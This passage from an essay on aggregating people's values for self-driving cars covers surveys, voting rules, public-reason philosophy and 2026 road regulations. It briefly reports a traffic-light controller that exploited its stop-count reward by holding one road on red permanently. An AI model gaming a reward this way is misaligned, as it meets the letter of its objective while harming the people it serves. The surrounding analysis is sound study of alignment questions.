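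In most scenarios, the viewpoint made no significant difference to the choice. The exception was a scenario in which a car carrying two people could either hit two pedestrians or drive towards a cliff edge. Passengers were less willing than the others to accept danger to the people in the car, and an observer's odds of accepting it were about five times a passenger's. When the alternative was crashing into a parked van, which looks survivable, nearly everyone chose that. Each condition had so few people that the study could easily have missed smaller effects in the other scenarios.

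Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found a clearer pattern. In their first experiment, 325 people imagined being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and decided whether a car should kill its one passenger or the people in the road. With one or two pedestrians at risk, the pedestrian group was the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, the passenger group was the least willing, and observers fell in between. With five or ten at risk, the great majority of the pedestrian and observer groups wanted to sacrifice the passenger. The passenger group also became more willing, but remained more reluctant than the other two. Most participants were young women, many of them probably students, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

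*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which pools more than ten thousand decisions from seven studies, found that asking people to answer as impartial observers doesn't necessarily remove the bias. It also found that people were more inclined to sacrifice the passenger under time pressure and gave more weight to the total harm when they had longer to deliberate. In Kallioinen and colleagues' study, observers were among the least confident when choosing between children and adults, which would be surprising if they had the clearest view.

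It seems better to ask each person from several viewpoints and report the answers separately. Kallioinen and colleagues cite other researchers' suggestion that people may reconcile their conflicting answers if they explicitly consider both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. If the answers still conflict, averaging them hides a decision about how much each position should count. If two-thirds of respondents answer as passengers, the result will favor passengers more than if two-thirds answer as pedestrians, even if both samples perfectly represent the same town.

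### From crashes to ordinary traffic

All these studies concern events that most drivers never face, and they leave out the uncertainty of real driving. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios assumed a car could recognise an elderly pedestrian and know who would die with complete certainty, and that no real car can do either. A commuter behind a cyclist faces small risks, a few minutes' delay and a rule about road markings. We can infer almost nothing about how much room she thinks a car should leave from the fact that she would save three strangers rather than one.

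Defenders of crash dilemmas reply that the scenarios stand for conflicts that show up only in statistics. Kallioinen and colleagues take this argument from Bonnefon and illustrate it by asking whether it would be acceptable for self-driving cars to reduce the total number of people harmed if a larger share of those harmed were pedestrians. This question applies to ordinary driving, since every choice of speed and distance shifts risk between people. But asking people the question directly would reveal more about their views on it than forcing them to choose between a baby and a doctor.

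Traffic lights are a less dramatic example of values in traffic. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, trained software to control a simulated crossing of two busy roads. They rewarded it for reducing stops, because cars pollute most when they pull away. The software found the best possible solution under this reward, which was to keep one road on green and the other on red permanently, so that each car on the second road stopped only once.

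Their alternative polls the approaching drivers every five seconds about what the light should aim for, such as fewer stops or shorter waits. A separate model for each aim rates the two possible actions, and the votes decide how much each model counts. Suppose six drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits, and the models give these ratings:

| | Keep the light as it is | Switch it |
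|---|---|---|
| Fewer stops | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shorter waits | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Majority vote (only the first row counts) | **0.6** | 0.4 |
| Proportional vote (60% and 40%) | 0.40 | **0.60** |

The light stays as it is under majority voting but switches under proportional voting, because the minority's aim makes a large difference here and the majority's makes a small one. Korecki and colleagues report that their approach did better overall on speeds, stops and waiting times. But only drivers vote, so pedestrians have no influence on how long they wait to cross.

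A survey about the commuter's road could use the same kind of everyday material. It would take a random sample of local people, with enough cyclists to analyse separately, and show them the actual road from a driver's and a cyclist's point of view. Then it would ask how many feet a car should leave between itself and a cyclist. It should also give people time to hear from one another, because few drivers know how a lorry's draught feels to a cyclist.

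### Letting models of voters decide

Even a good survey can't cover every situation a car will meet. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried to fill the gaps by predicting how people would vote. They built a working system in four steps from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people.

Each person chooses between pairs of outcomes. The researchers described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

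**Learn a model of each voter.** The software finds a weight for each of the 23 features that best explains the person's choices. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up gives each outcome a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the person would choose one over the other:

P(A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 3 gives 99.9%.

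The software averages the weights of all 1.3 million models in advance, because there is no time to run each model when a car is about to crash.

**Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues considered voting rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make an option lose because somebody moved it up their ranking, as most familiar rules do. They proved that applying any such rule to the preferences that the average model describes always makes the highest-scoring option win or tie for first place. Nobody therefore has to argue about which of these rules the car should use. Under two common rules, the winner also stays the same if some losing options drop out.

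But the proof is about the average model, and real voters can disagree with it. Suppose two people prefer staying on course to swerving by 1 point each, and a third prefers swerving by 3 points:

| Voter | Score for staying on course minus score for swerving | Probable choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | Stay on course (84%) |
| Second | +1 | Stay on course (84%) |
| Third | −3 | Swerve (99.9%) |
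| Average model | −0.33 | Swerve |

The car swerves, although two of the three would probably vote against it. This may be reasonable if the third person cares much more. But the model estimates the size of a person's scores from how predictable their choices are, and people can be predictable without caring much. A visitor who always clicks on the same kind of victim may have more influence than one who thinks hard about each case.

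The researchers checked how often such disagreements arise. With the Moral Machine data, the average model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Both figures compare models with other models, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million people themselves would have chosen in the new cases. In tests with simulated voters, the learning step reached 84.3% accuracy with 30 comparisons from each voter and 92.4% with 100, but the Moral Machine supplied only about 14 per person.

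Better data would help. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a similar system for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These people knew the work and had a stake in it, unlike most visitors to a website about crashes. For everyday overtaking, a panel of local drivers, cyclists and residents looks more promising than responses from a million anonymous website visitors.

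Averaging can also leave a minority with little influence. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) addresses this fairness concern by learning one model for each country and letting the country models vote over a long series of decisions. This protects small countries from large ones, but it doesn't help cyclists who are a minority in every country, because the designers grouped people by country.

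### Three manoeuvres and 23 voters

Voting with rankings avoids comparing the strength of people's feelings, but it brings back the cycle in which the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker left every manoeuvre losing to another. More voters don't necessarily remove it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, which also works for the commuter's road:

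| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pass within the lane | Use the opposite lane | Stay behind |
| 4 | Pass within the lane | Stay behind | Use the opposite lane |
| 9 | Use the opposite lane | Stay behind | Pass within the lane |
| 4 | Stay behind | Pass within the lane | Use the opposite lane |
| 2 | Stay behind | Use the opposite lane | Pass within the lane |

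Passing within the lane beats using the opposite lane by 12 votes to 11. Using the opposite lane beats staying behind by 13 to 10. Staying behind beats passing within the lane by 15 to 8. Three respectable voting rules then pick three different winners:

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first choice, one for a second; the totals are 25, 24 and 20 | Stay behind |
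| Instant runoff | Staying behind has the fewest first choices and drops out; its votes move to the next choice, giving 12 to 11 | Pass within the lane |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest of the three majorities, the 12 to 11 | Use the opposite lane |

So a manufacturer could hold an honest vote and still get the manoeuvre it wanted by choosing the rule afterwards.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule will remove every difficulty of this kind. He asked for a way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that meets four conditions:

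1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Most voting rules, including the Borda count, give up the fourth condition. Under the Borda count, staying behind beats using the opposite lane by 25 points to 24. If a parked van makes it impossible to pass within the lane, only those two options remain, and using the opposite lane wins by 13 to 10, although nobody has changed their mind about the two. A car that used this rule could therefore change its choice because its planner had failed to list a manoeuvre that would have lost anyway.

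The theorem doesn't apply to Noothigattu and colleagues' average model because the model uses scores, and averages of scores can't form a cycle. Averaging them requires assuming that a point in one person's scores is equal to a point in another's.

Asking a simpler question can also prevent cycles. If people vote on a minimum passing distance, and each person likes a distance less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting can't produce a cycle. The median favourite beats every other distance in a head-to-head vote. A town could set a passing distance this way even if it couldn't agree on how to rank manoeuvres.

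### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues recommend that developers make these choices openly, using what researchers already know about voting. They write mainly about language models, which are trained on many people's judgements, combined in ways that nobody explicitly chose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, reports conditions under which some of these methods provably lack properties that are desirable in a voting rule.

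When developers can't consult everyone a system affects, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing participants the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They also advise developers to choose a form of feedback that people find natural, that reveals something about their values and that the software can use. Finally, they recommend recording who gave each answer, so that developers can combine the groups' answers in a separate, visible step.

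The right voting rule depends on the job. For cars, one important property is that near-duplicate options don't affect the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a vote between two restaurants in which somebody splits the more popular one into two options by listing its floors separately. A car's planner does something similar whenever it generates many almost identical paths. If 52% of people want the car to pass and 48% want it to stay behind, passing should win. But under a rule that counts only first choices, if the planner lists two passes that differ by an inch, the 52% may split into 26% and 26%, and staying behind would then win.

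People may also answer dishonestly to get their way. Suppose three residents want minimum distances of 3, 6 and 6 feet, and the town uses the average, 5. The first resident can lower it to 4 by answering 0. If the town uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether she answers 3 or 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting, but the median doesn't when the choice is a single number like this one.

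They also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, such as one for each country. This suits a chatbot better than a car, because cyclists and drivers in the same town can't each have their own rule for the same overtaking manoeuvre.

### Fair votes and unjust results

Suppose 90 drivers and 10 cyclists vote on the minimum passing distance. Every driver votes for two feet, and every cyclist votes for five. The sample is perfect, every vote counts equally, nobody gains by lying, and majority preferences don't form a cycle. The median is two feet, which saves drivers a few seconds on each trip but leaves cyclists riding with cars passing two feet away.

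The procedure has worked as designed. Conditions like Arrow's concern how a rule treats votes, not what people may vote for. Even unanimity doesn't protect people who have no vote. If every adult in town wants cars to drive fast past the school, the third condition requires the combined answer to favor it too, even though the children bear the risk.

Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias. That wouldn't mean people want to share the road with racist cars, they say, and building such cars would be wrong even if people did. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* quotes a milder complaint from Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, that respondents favoured "some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals".

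Better information and discussion would probably remove some of the worst answers. A driver who has spent an afternoon with cyclists, for example, may no longer answer "two feet." But discussion can't guarantee that all of the worst answers will go, because drivers may fully understand the danger and still prefer to save time.

The more reliable solution is to exclude some options from the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues use their voting system only when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and no legal constraint settles what it should do. They call adding ethical and legal principles the most important next step. A town could likewise vote on any passing distance above a safe minimum, but not on whether cyclists are entitled to that minimum.

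## Setting limits through law and public justification

If a town isn't allowed to vote for a passing distance of two feet, someone set that limit in advance, and drivers who wanted two feet can ask for the reason. Appealing to one moral theory won't satisfy drivers who reject it, and a poll can't justify the limit because it would have favored two feet. Some philosophers therefore argue for a third approach, in which a self-driving car follows rules that people with very different values could each accept.

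### Why a left turn is a political matter

In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (Communications of the ACM), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich asks whether self-driving cars should turn left across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but across a large fleet the turns will cause a significant number of injuries. Sending every car round the block instead would make journeys longer. Merging onto a highway and taking a short cut through a school zone involve the same trade-off between safety and mobility.

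Himmelreich doubts that moral theory can settle this. A utilitarian would probably allow left turns if the time saved created enough happiness, but nobody has shown that utilitarianism is correct. Even a correct theory wouldn't be enough, because people should be free to do what they believe is right and to make some mistakes. Surveys measure disagreement without showing how to resolve it, and their results can reflect prejudice. For example, drivers' willingness to stop at a crosswalk may vary with the pedestrian's race.

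Himmelreich concludes that the question is partly about who has the authority to decide. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, a private company might have no right to regulate it. A carmaker could be right about left turns and still not be entitled to impose its answer on a whole city. He wants companies to open up decisions that affect people's liberty, safety or opportunities, for example through government regulation or public deliberation. He would also let passengers set some of the driving parameters.

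### The argument from public reason

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, develop this into a method, using the political philosophy of John Rawls. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-driving cars expose passengers and other road users to a risk of injury and death. A liberal democracy has to protect life and bodily integrity, so it must regulate them.
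2. Regulation is coercive. It limits what engineers may build, what companies may sell and how people may travel.
3. Coercion that affects basic rights is legitimate only if the state can justify it to the citizens who live under it.
4. Those citizens hold religions and philosophies that are reasonable but incompatible, and free discussion won't bring them all round to one.
5. The justification therefore can't depend on any one of these doctrines. It has to start from commitments that all reasonable citizens share.

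Rawls called the shared commitments an overlapping consensus, and arguing from them public reason. People can share a commitment for different reasons. Brändle and Schmidt give two reasons for a car to take on some extra risk to protect a cyclist. The cyclist would suffer worse injuries in a collision, and it is unfair to burden the cyclist with a danger that the car's speed and weight create. A utilitarian might accept the rule for the first reason and a Kantian for the second, so they can agree on the rule without sharing a moral theory.

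Shared commitments can also conflict. Most people believe in a right to get around, and most believe that nobody may impose a serious health risk on someone else. Brändle and Schmidt would work out several ways to adjust these commitments so that they fit together, then choose the most plausible overall. One version might forbid a car to add any risk to a cyclist, which would end most overtaking. Another might allow any risk that saves enough time, which would leave the cyclist little right to safety. A third might allow overtaking only with a generous gap. Any commitment can be revised, and new experience can reopen the question.

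This differs from a bargain. In the vote between 90 drivers and 10 cyclists, the drivers could get two feet because they outnumbered the cyclists, but being outnumbered gives the cyclists no reason to think the rule fair. Brändle and Schmidt, following Rawls, expect such a settlement to last only as long as the balance of power behind it. They think that people who accept a rule as just have their own reasons to comply with it, and that engineers also benefit from rules that don't change after every election.

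### What the method excludes, and where it gives no answer

Public reason rules out programming every car with utilitarianism or the teaching of one church. It would probably also rule out a setting that values the passenger's life above a stranger's, since the stranger can't share the reason "because it's my life." Majority support is not enough to justify a setting either. Brändle and Schmidt treat the Moral Machine's results as limited evidence about what people believe, which still has to fit with people's other commitments and with existing law.

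The method is less clear about tourists and other non-citizens, because its justification is addressed to the members of one democratic society. Basic rights can partly protect them, since citizens may share a belief that everyone on the road has a right not to be run over, but this protection depends on what the citizens happen to believe.

In some societies the shared commitments may be too few or too vague to produce precise rules. Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding automated cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers in the meantime. They object, however, that traffic law relies on ideas such as "anticipatory driving", which are hard to turn into software. They also think this stopgap would waste a chance to adopt better rules that only a machine could follow consistently.

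If people can't agree even on what counts as an adequate human driver, the result might be a ban on the technology. A society with many shared values could also ban it, if those values forbade automated decisions about risk or if engineers couldn't build the values into the system. Brändle and Schmidt doubt that such a ban would hold up against the expected benefits.

A more ordinary difficulty is that several rules may pass the test of public reason. Drivers and cyclists could each reasonably accept a passing distance of four, five or six feet. Public reason can rule out two feet and leave the exact distance to a legislature or a local vote.

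### Whose values the drafters write in

Someone still has to write the rules, and drafters can mistake their own opinions for common ground. A transport official who drives to work, for example, may sincerely think that everyone accepts cars passing close to cyclists. Drafters also decide who counts as "reasonable". The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised Rawls for putting morality before politics, and a sceptic might say that public reason does the same, but less openly.

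Brändle and Schmidt reply that Rawls's later work starts from what actual citizens share, which is partly an empirical question. They admit that researchers could be wrong about what people share or how much weight people give it. Their approach doesn't remove the drafters' values, but it requires drafters to publish their reasons in terms that others can dispute, which a carmaker doesn't have to do when it privately weighs delay against a cyclist's comfort.

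How much this helps depends on who can dispute the draft. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the group that has drafted United Nations rules for automated driving since 2019 as regulators, industry and technical experts. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures asked the group to include animals in the definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and that the group postponed the matter until July. The draft already described how animals behave on roads, so the dispute was about whether animals should count as road users. Changing one definition can change the reference group, and few people outside such meetings would notice.

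### Germany and the European experts

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property. In unavoidable accidents, they prohibit any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although the commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Under the rules, those who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

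The last rule gives priority to the bystander. In Millar's tunnel case, Steve chose to travel by car, so his car may not kill an uninvolved person to save him. The rule is harder to apply to a cyclist, who is also taking part in traffic but adds much less danger than a car. Treating involvement as a matter of degree would favour the cyclist, but it would also require a way to measure involvement.

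The ban on offsetting victims against one another seems to conflict with reducing the number of injuries. One way to reconcile them is to consider when the choice is made. Better brakes, or a lower speed near schools, reduce everyone's risk before anybody knows who might be hit, whereas steering into one identifiable person to save two others sacrifices that person for them.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The Act requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and, when danger to some life is unavoidable, not to weigh people by personal features. The vehicles therefore may not favor the young, even if most people surveyed would want them to. The clause omits the commission's separate rule about uninvolved people, so the statute is clearer about treating everyone equally than about protecting bystanders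 first.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an independent group of experts advising the European Commission, shifted the emphasis from crashes to the risks of ordinary driving. The experts recommended that automated vehicles help reduce inequality between road users, since pedestrians and cyclists are harmed out of proportion to the danger they cause. A car might therefore drive more cautiously near a cyclist than near a lorry. This is compatible with the German ban because it distinguishes people by their exposure to harm rather than by their personal characteristics.

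The recommendations are only advice, but the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles are binding. The rules leave member states the right to regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

### The careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which also assigns legal responsibility for how automated vehicles drive, requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for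 judging whether a person is driving safely.

The law judges motorists against an ideal, the careful and competent driver. A motorist who passes a cyclist at two feet can't defend herself by proving that most motorists do the same, because a careful and competent driver would have left more room. Average driving includes the driving of people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones.

The same car can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 1 crash per million miles, while impaired and distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 11 crashes per million miles. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles. An automated car with 1.5 crashes per million miles crashes 25% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one. If it replaces only careful drivers, crashes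 will increase.

The Department for Transport published a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper of 17 June. The public had until 9 September to respond, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles. Several of them bear on the cyclist:

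- The car should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road.
- It should behave in ways that other road users understand.
- It should improve safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
- It should be considerate around those most at risk in a collision.

The first of these largely settles the passing distance. The Highway Code advises human drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles an hour, and more at higher speeds. Under the draft, the transport secretary would have to consider whether a self-driving car follows this guidance before allowing the car on the road.

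The third principle is weaker than the accompanying explanation. Elsewhere in *Automated vehicles*, the department writes that better safety overall shouldn't come at the expense of any group. But the principle bans only *disproportionate* increases, which seems to allow proportionate ones. Suppose automated cars cut yearly casualties in a town from 100 to 60, while casualties among cyclists rise from 10 to 12. This result conflicts with the explanation, but a manufacturer could argue that the principle allows it. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, had warned the government that comparing automated vehicles with human drivers in aggregate risks "masking important differences".

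### Filling in the ideal

A standard based on an ideal driver requires someone to decide what good driving is. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops that the British government commissioned with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Participants accepted "careful and competent" as a benchmark only once it was clear that this meant better than average driving, and some wanted to add "considerate".

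The participants weren't a representative sample, but the split suggests that people's ideal of careful driving depends on whether they usually encounter cars as drivers or on foot. A carmaker that asked only motorists to describe careful driving would get a more lenient description than one that also asked pedestrians. Participants wanted the government to set the standard and distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers.

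Officials don't agree on the ideal either. The draft statement says any data from human drivers should represent those who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The workshop report recommends telling the public that the benchmark matches only "the very best drivers". The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners. Filtering the data by the draft statement's criteria wouldn't be enough, because a sober, attentive and law-abiding driver may still crowd cyclists where the law sets no minimum distance.

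The British government also considered a higher standard. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted something more ambitious. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined a measurable one, and because extra demands could delay cars that would save lives. Companies had made similar arguments. The argument about delay depends on how safe the cars are. The department cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Cars with that safety record are probably safer than most careful drivers too, but crash figures don't include cyclists whom a car frightens without touching.

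### The United Nations rules

The same ideal appears in the first worldwide rules for automated driving, which a UN forum on vehicle standards approved in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. There are two instruments with largely the same technical content:

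| | UN Regulation | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others | The United States, China, Canada and others |
| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it | A template that each country may adopt in whole or in part |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Needs national rules to take effect |

On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified treaty members that they have six months to object to the binding version. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US regulator NHTSA, explains that each country decides how much of the template to put into its own law.

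Both instruments require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the manufacturer writes and an authority or assessor reviews. A British proposal from May, included in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply this standard and allow for national differences. They could compare the car with a reference driver or with a list of good behaviours. Another proposal in the same document would let them use more than one approach, with none presumed better.

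The manufacturer writes the first description of the careful driver its car must match. This is reasonable on subjects the manufacturer knows most about, such as stopping distances in rain. But when the description covers how long a car may follow close behind a cyclist, a reviewer should ask whose idea of careful driving the manufacturer used.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, objects that the human benchmark has no defined baseline. It prefers measurable tests and would replace some absolute duties with a requirement to avoid "unreasonable risk". The complaint about vagueness is fair, but "unreasonable" is no more precise than "careful". American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles, so a vague standard would leave them to decide what risk is reasonable for everyone else.

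### Where the rules run out

Even a detailed traffic code doesn't anticipate everything. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method with 398 criteria for checking whether a car obeys the rules of the road. Passing all of them wouldn't tell an engineer what to do when a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid line. A human driver would usually wait for a gap and go round. The various rules treat lawbreaking differently:

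| Source | What happens when a rule stands in the way |
|---|---|
| German law since 2021 | If the car can't continue lawfully, it moves to a safe state and proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor |
| European experts, 2020 | Lawmakers should consider changing the rule, permitting exceptions or handing the decision to a human |
| UK Act, 2024 | The car must have an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence |
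| UN rules, 2026 | The car "shall comply with traffic rules" under the relevant local law |

The German procedure suits the case of the van, because a person can look at the scene and approve a way round it. It doesn't help the commuter, whose car can lawfully follow the cyclist for miles. The British wording allows for occasional error, but it is hard to read as permission to break a rule on purpose. Of the four approaches, only the European experts' directly addresses a rule that works badly. A legislature could let cars cross the line to pass slow cyclists when the road ahead is clear, and human drivers would then know what to expect.

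Local customs are harder to write down. In some places, drivers let buses pull out or wave each other through narrow gaps, and a car that never does this will confuse people. In others, drivers habitually fail to stop at crossings. Under the draft British principles, a car should be predictable and obey the law, but these aims conflict wherever most drivers speed. One way to sort customs, based on public reason, is to ask whether the people a custom puts at risk could accept it. Pedestrians have little reason to object if a car lets a bus go first, but they have good reason to if it doesn't stop at a crossing.

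Emergencies leave no time for that kind of reflection. The law firm Stewarts describes a driverless vehicle that blocked emergency medical services near the scene of a mass shooting in Texas. The draft British principles require cars to recognise the emergency services and follow their instructions, such as when a police officer waves a car aside. But this requirement doesn't clearly cover an ambulance stuck behind a car at a red light with nobody directing traffic.

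The draft UN rules raise a similar problem after a crash. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, they require the car to stay where it is unless a road safety official directs it to move, although on many American roads no official will arrive soon. Staying there preserves the scene and avoids a second collision. But a careful and competent driver would move the car if it were blocking the only lane to an injured cyclist.

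## Building several groups' claims into the driving software

An engineer who wants a car to drive like a careful and competent human still has to turn that ideal into software. When the law allows several manoeuvres, or a regulator permits exceptions, the software has to choose between the claims of the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker.

### How a car scores its options

Many self-driving cars plan in a short, repeating loop. The software predicts where everyone nearby will go in the next few seconds, generates paths the car could physically follow, and steers along the one with the best weighted score for safety, comfort, progress and other aims.

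Making progress mostly benefits the people in the car, while leaving a wide gap mostly benefits the cyclist. An engineer who raises the weight on progress therefore gives the passengers' claim more influence, perhaps while thinking of the weight as an ordinary engineering setting.

This is easier to see if the software scores each path separately for each group. Suppose engineers rate three manoeuvres on the commuter's road from 0 (very bad for that group) to 1 (very good). The numbers are invented:

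| | Passenger | Cyclist | Lawmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Overtake wide, across the double line | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The software multiplies each rating by the group's weight and adds up the results. The weights always sum to 1:

| Weights | Stay behind | Overtake wide | Squeeze past | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
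| All three groups equal | 0.60 | **0.67** | 0.60 | overtakes wide |
| Lawmaker counts double | **0.70** | 0.58 | 0.65 | stays behind |
| Cyclist left out, other two equal | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.85** | squeezes past |

The three rows differ only in the reference group, and each group leads to a different manoeuvre. The road, the sensors and everyone's opinion of each manoeuvre stay the same.

Small changes to the weights can change what the car does. If the passenger and the lawmaker have equal weights, the car starts squeezing past once the cyclist's weight falls below about 71% of theirs. If the passenger and the cyclist have equal weights, the car stays behind once the lawmaker's weight is about 29% higher than theirs. An engineer who slightly adjusts a weight to make the ride feel less hesitant could change how a whole fleet treats cyclists.

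### Putting reasons in order

A manufacturer could rank the claims instead of weighting them, so that the car acts on a lower claim only when no higher one conflicts with it. One such ranking is Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale, which orders reasons from near ones, such as steering right, to distant ones, such as getting home safely, with a society's laws and values at the far end. Distant reasons are more general and take effect through nearer ones, as when a plan to go home becomes a series of turns. Nearness depends only on this order, so someone on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle away from a crater has a near reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

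The scale also sorts people, at least roughly. Drivers and passengers tend to supply the near reasons and governments the distant ones, so a ranking of reasons is partly a ranking of groups. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a sample algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that rule 1 allows.

Two stories set on the same foggy winter night illustrate this. In one, Lucy's car lets her drive at first because nothing more distant than her immediate intention forbids it. It takes back control when she fails to slow down for a wrecked car she hasn't seen, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her own plan to get home safely.

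John drives the same route after working late, with the automation on. His car goes round the wreck and starts to pull over. John knows he ought to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both controls, parks with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help.

Lucy's car overrides her for the sake of her own plan, while John's car overrides him for the sake of other people, because it ranks his legal duty to rescue, a more distant reason, above his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't advocating cars like John's, and point out that designers could instead put some near reasons ahead of distant ones. That policy would let John drive on, favouring individual freedom over society's rules.

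A car can follow this kind of ranking without understanding a law, because people can build reasons into the technology and its surroundings, as a road authority does when it paints a double line.

On the commuter's road, the two rules stop the car from crossing the double line, because the commuter's wish to pass conflicts with a more distant law. But they may let the car squeeze past the cyclist within the lane if the law sets no minimum passing distance. The cyclist's wish for more room is about as near to the manoeuvre as the commuter's wish to pass, so the scale doesn't clearly rank them. The rules protect the cyclist only if a lawmaker, or somebody else at the distant end of the scale, has taken cyclists into account.

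Distance is also a poor measure of importance. If a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by crossing the line, a literal reading of rule 1 keeps the car in its lane, because the intention to swerve is near and the lane rule is distant. A designer could fix this by placing the duty to protect life beyond the lane rule. But the reason to place it there is that a child's life matters more than staying in the lane, which has nothing to do with distance.

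It seems better to rank the values themselves. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose that designers fix an order of values for particular driving conditions and specify when the car must hand a decision to someone else. To find that order, developers start with rough assumptions, simulate encounters, and look for lawful behaviour that might still trouble people. They then show those encounters to the people concerned. In one example, cyclists feel intimidated by cars that pass too closely, and their feedback might reveal that spray and noise matter as well as distance. Cyclists can then influence the ranking without waiting for a lawmaker.

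However, any strict ranking has the same drawback as a fixed limit, because the smallest breach of a higher claim outweighs everything below it.

### Weighing each group's reasons

Weights allow compromises that a strict ranking forbids. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, use them to turn the tracking condition into a score. Their method works in four steps:

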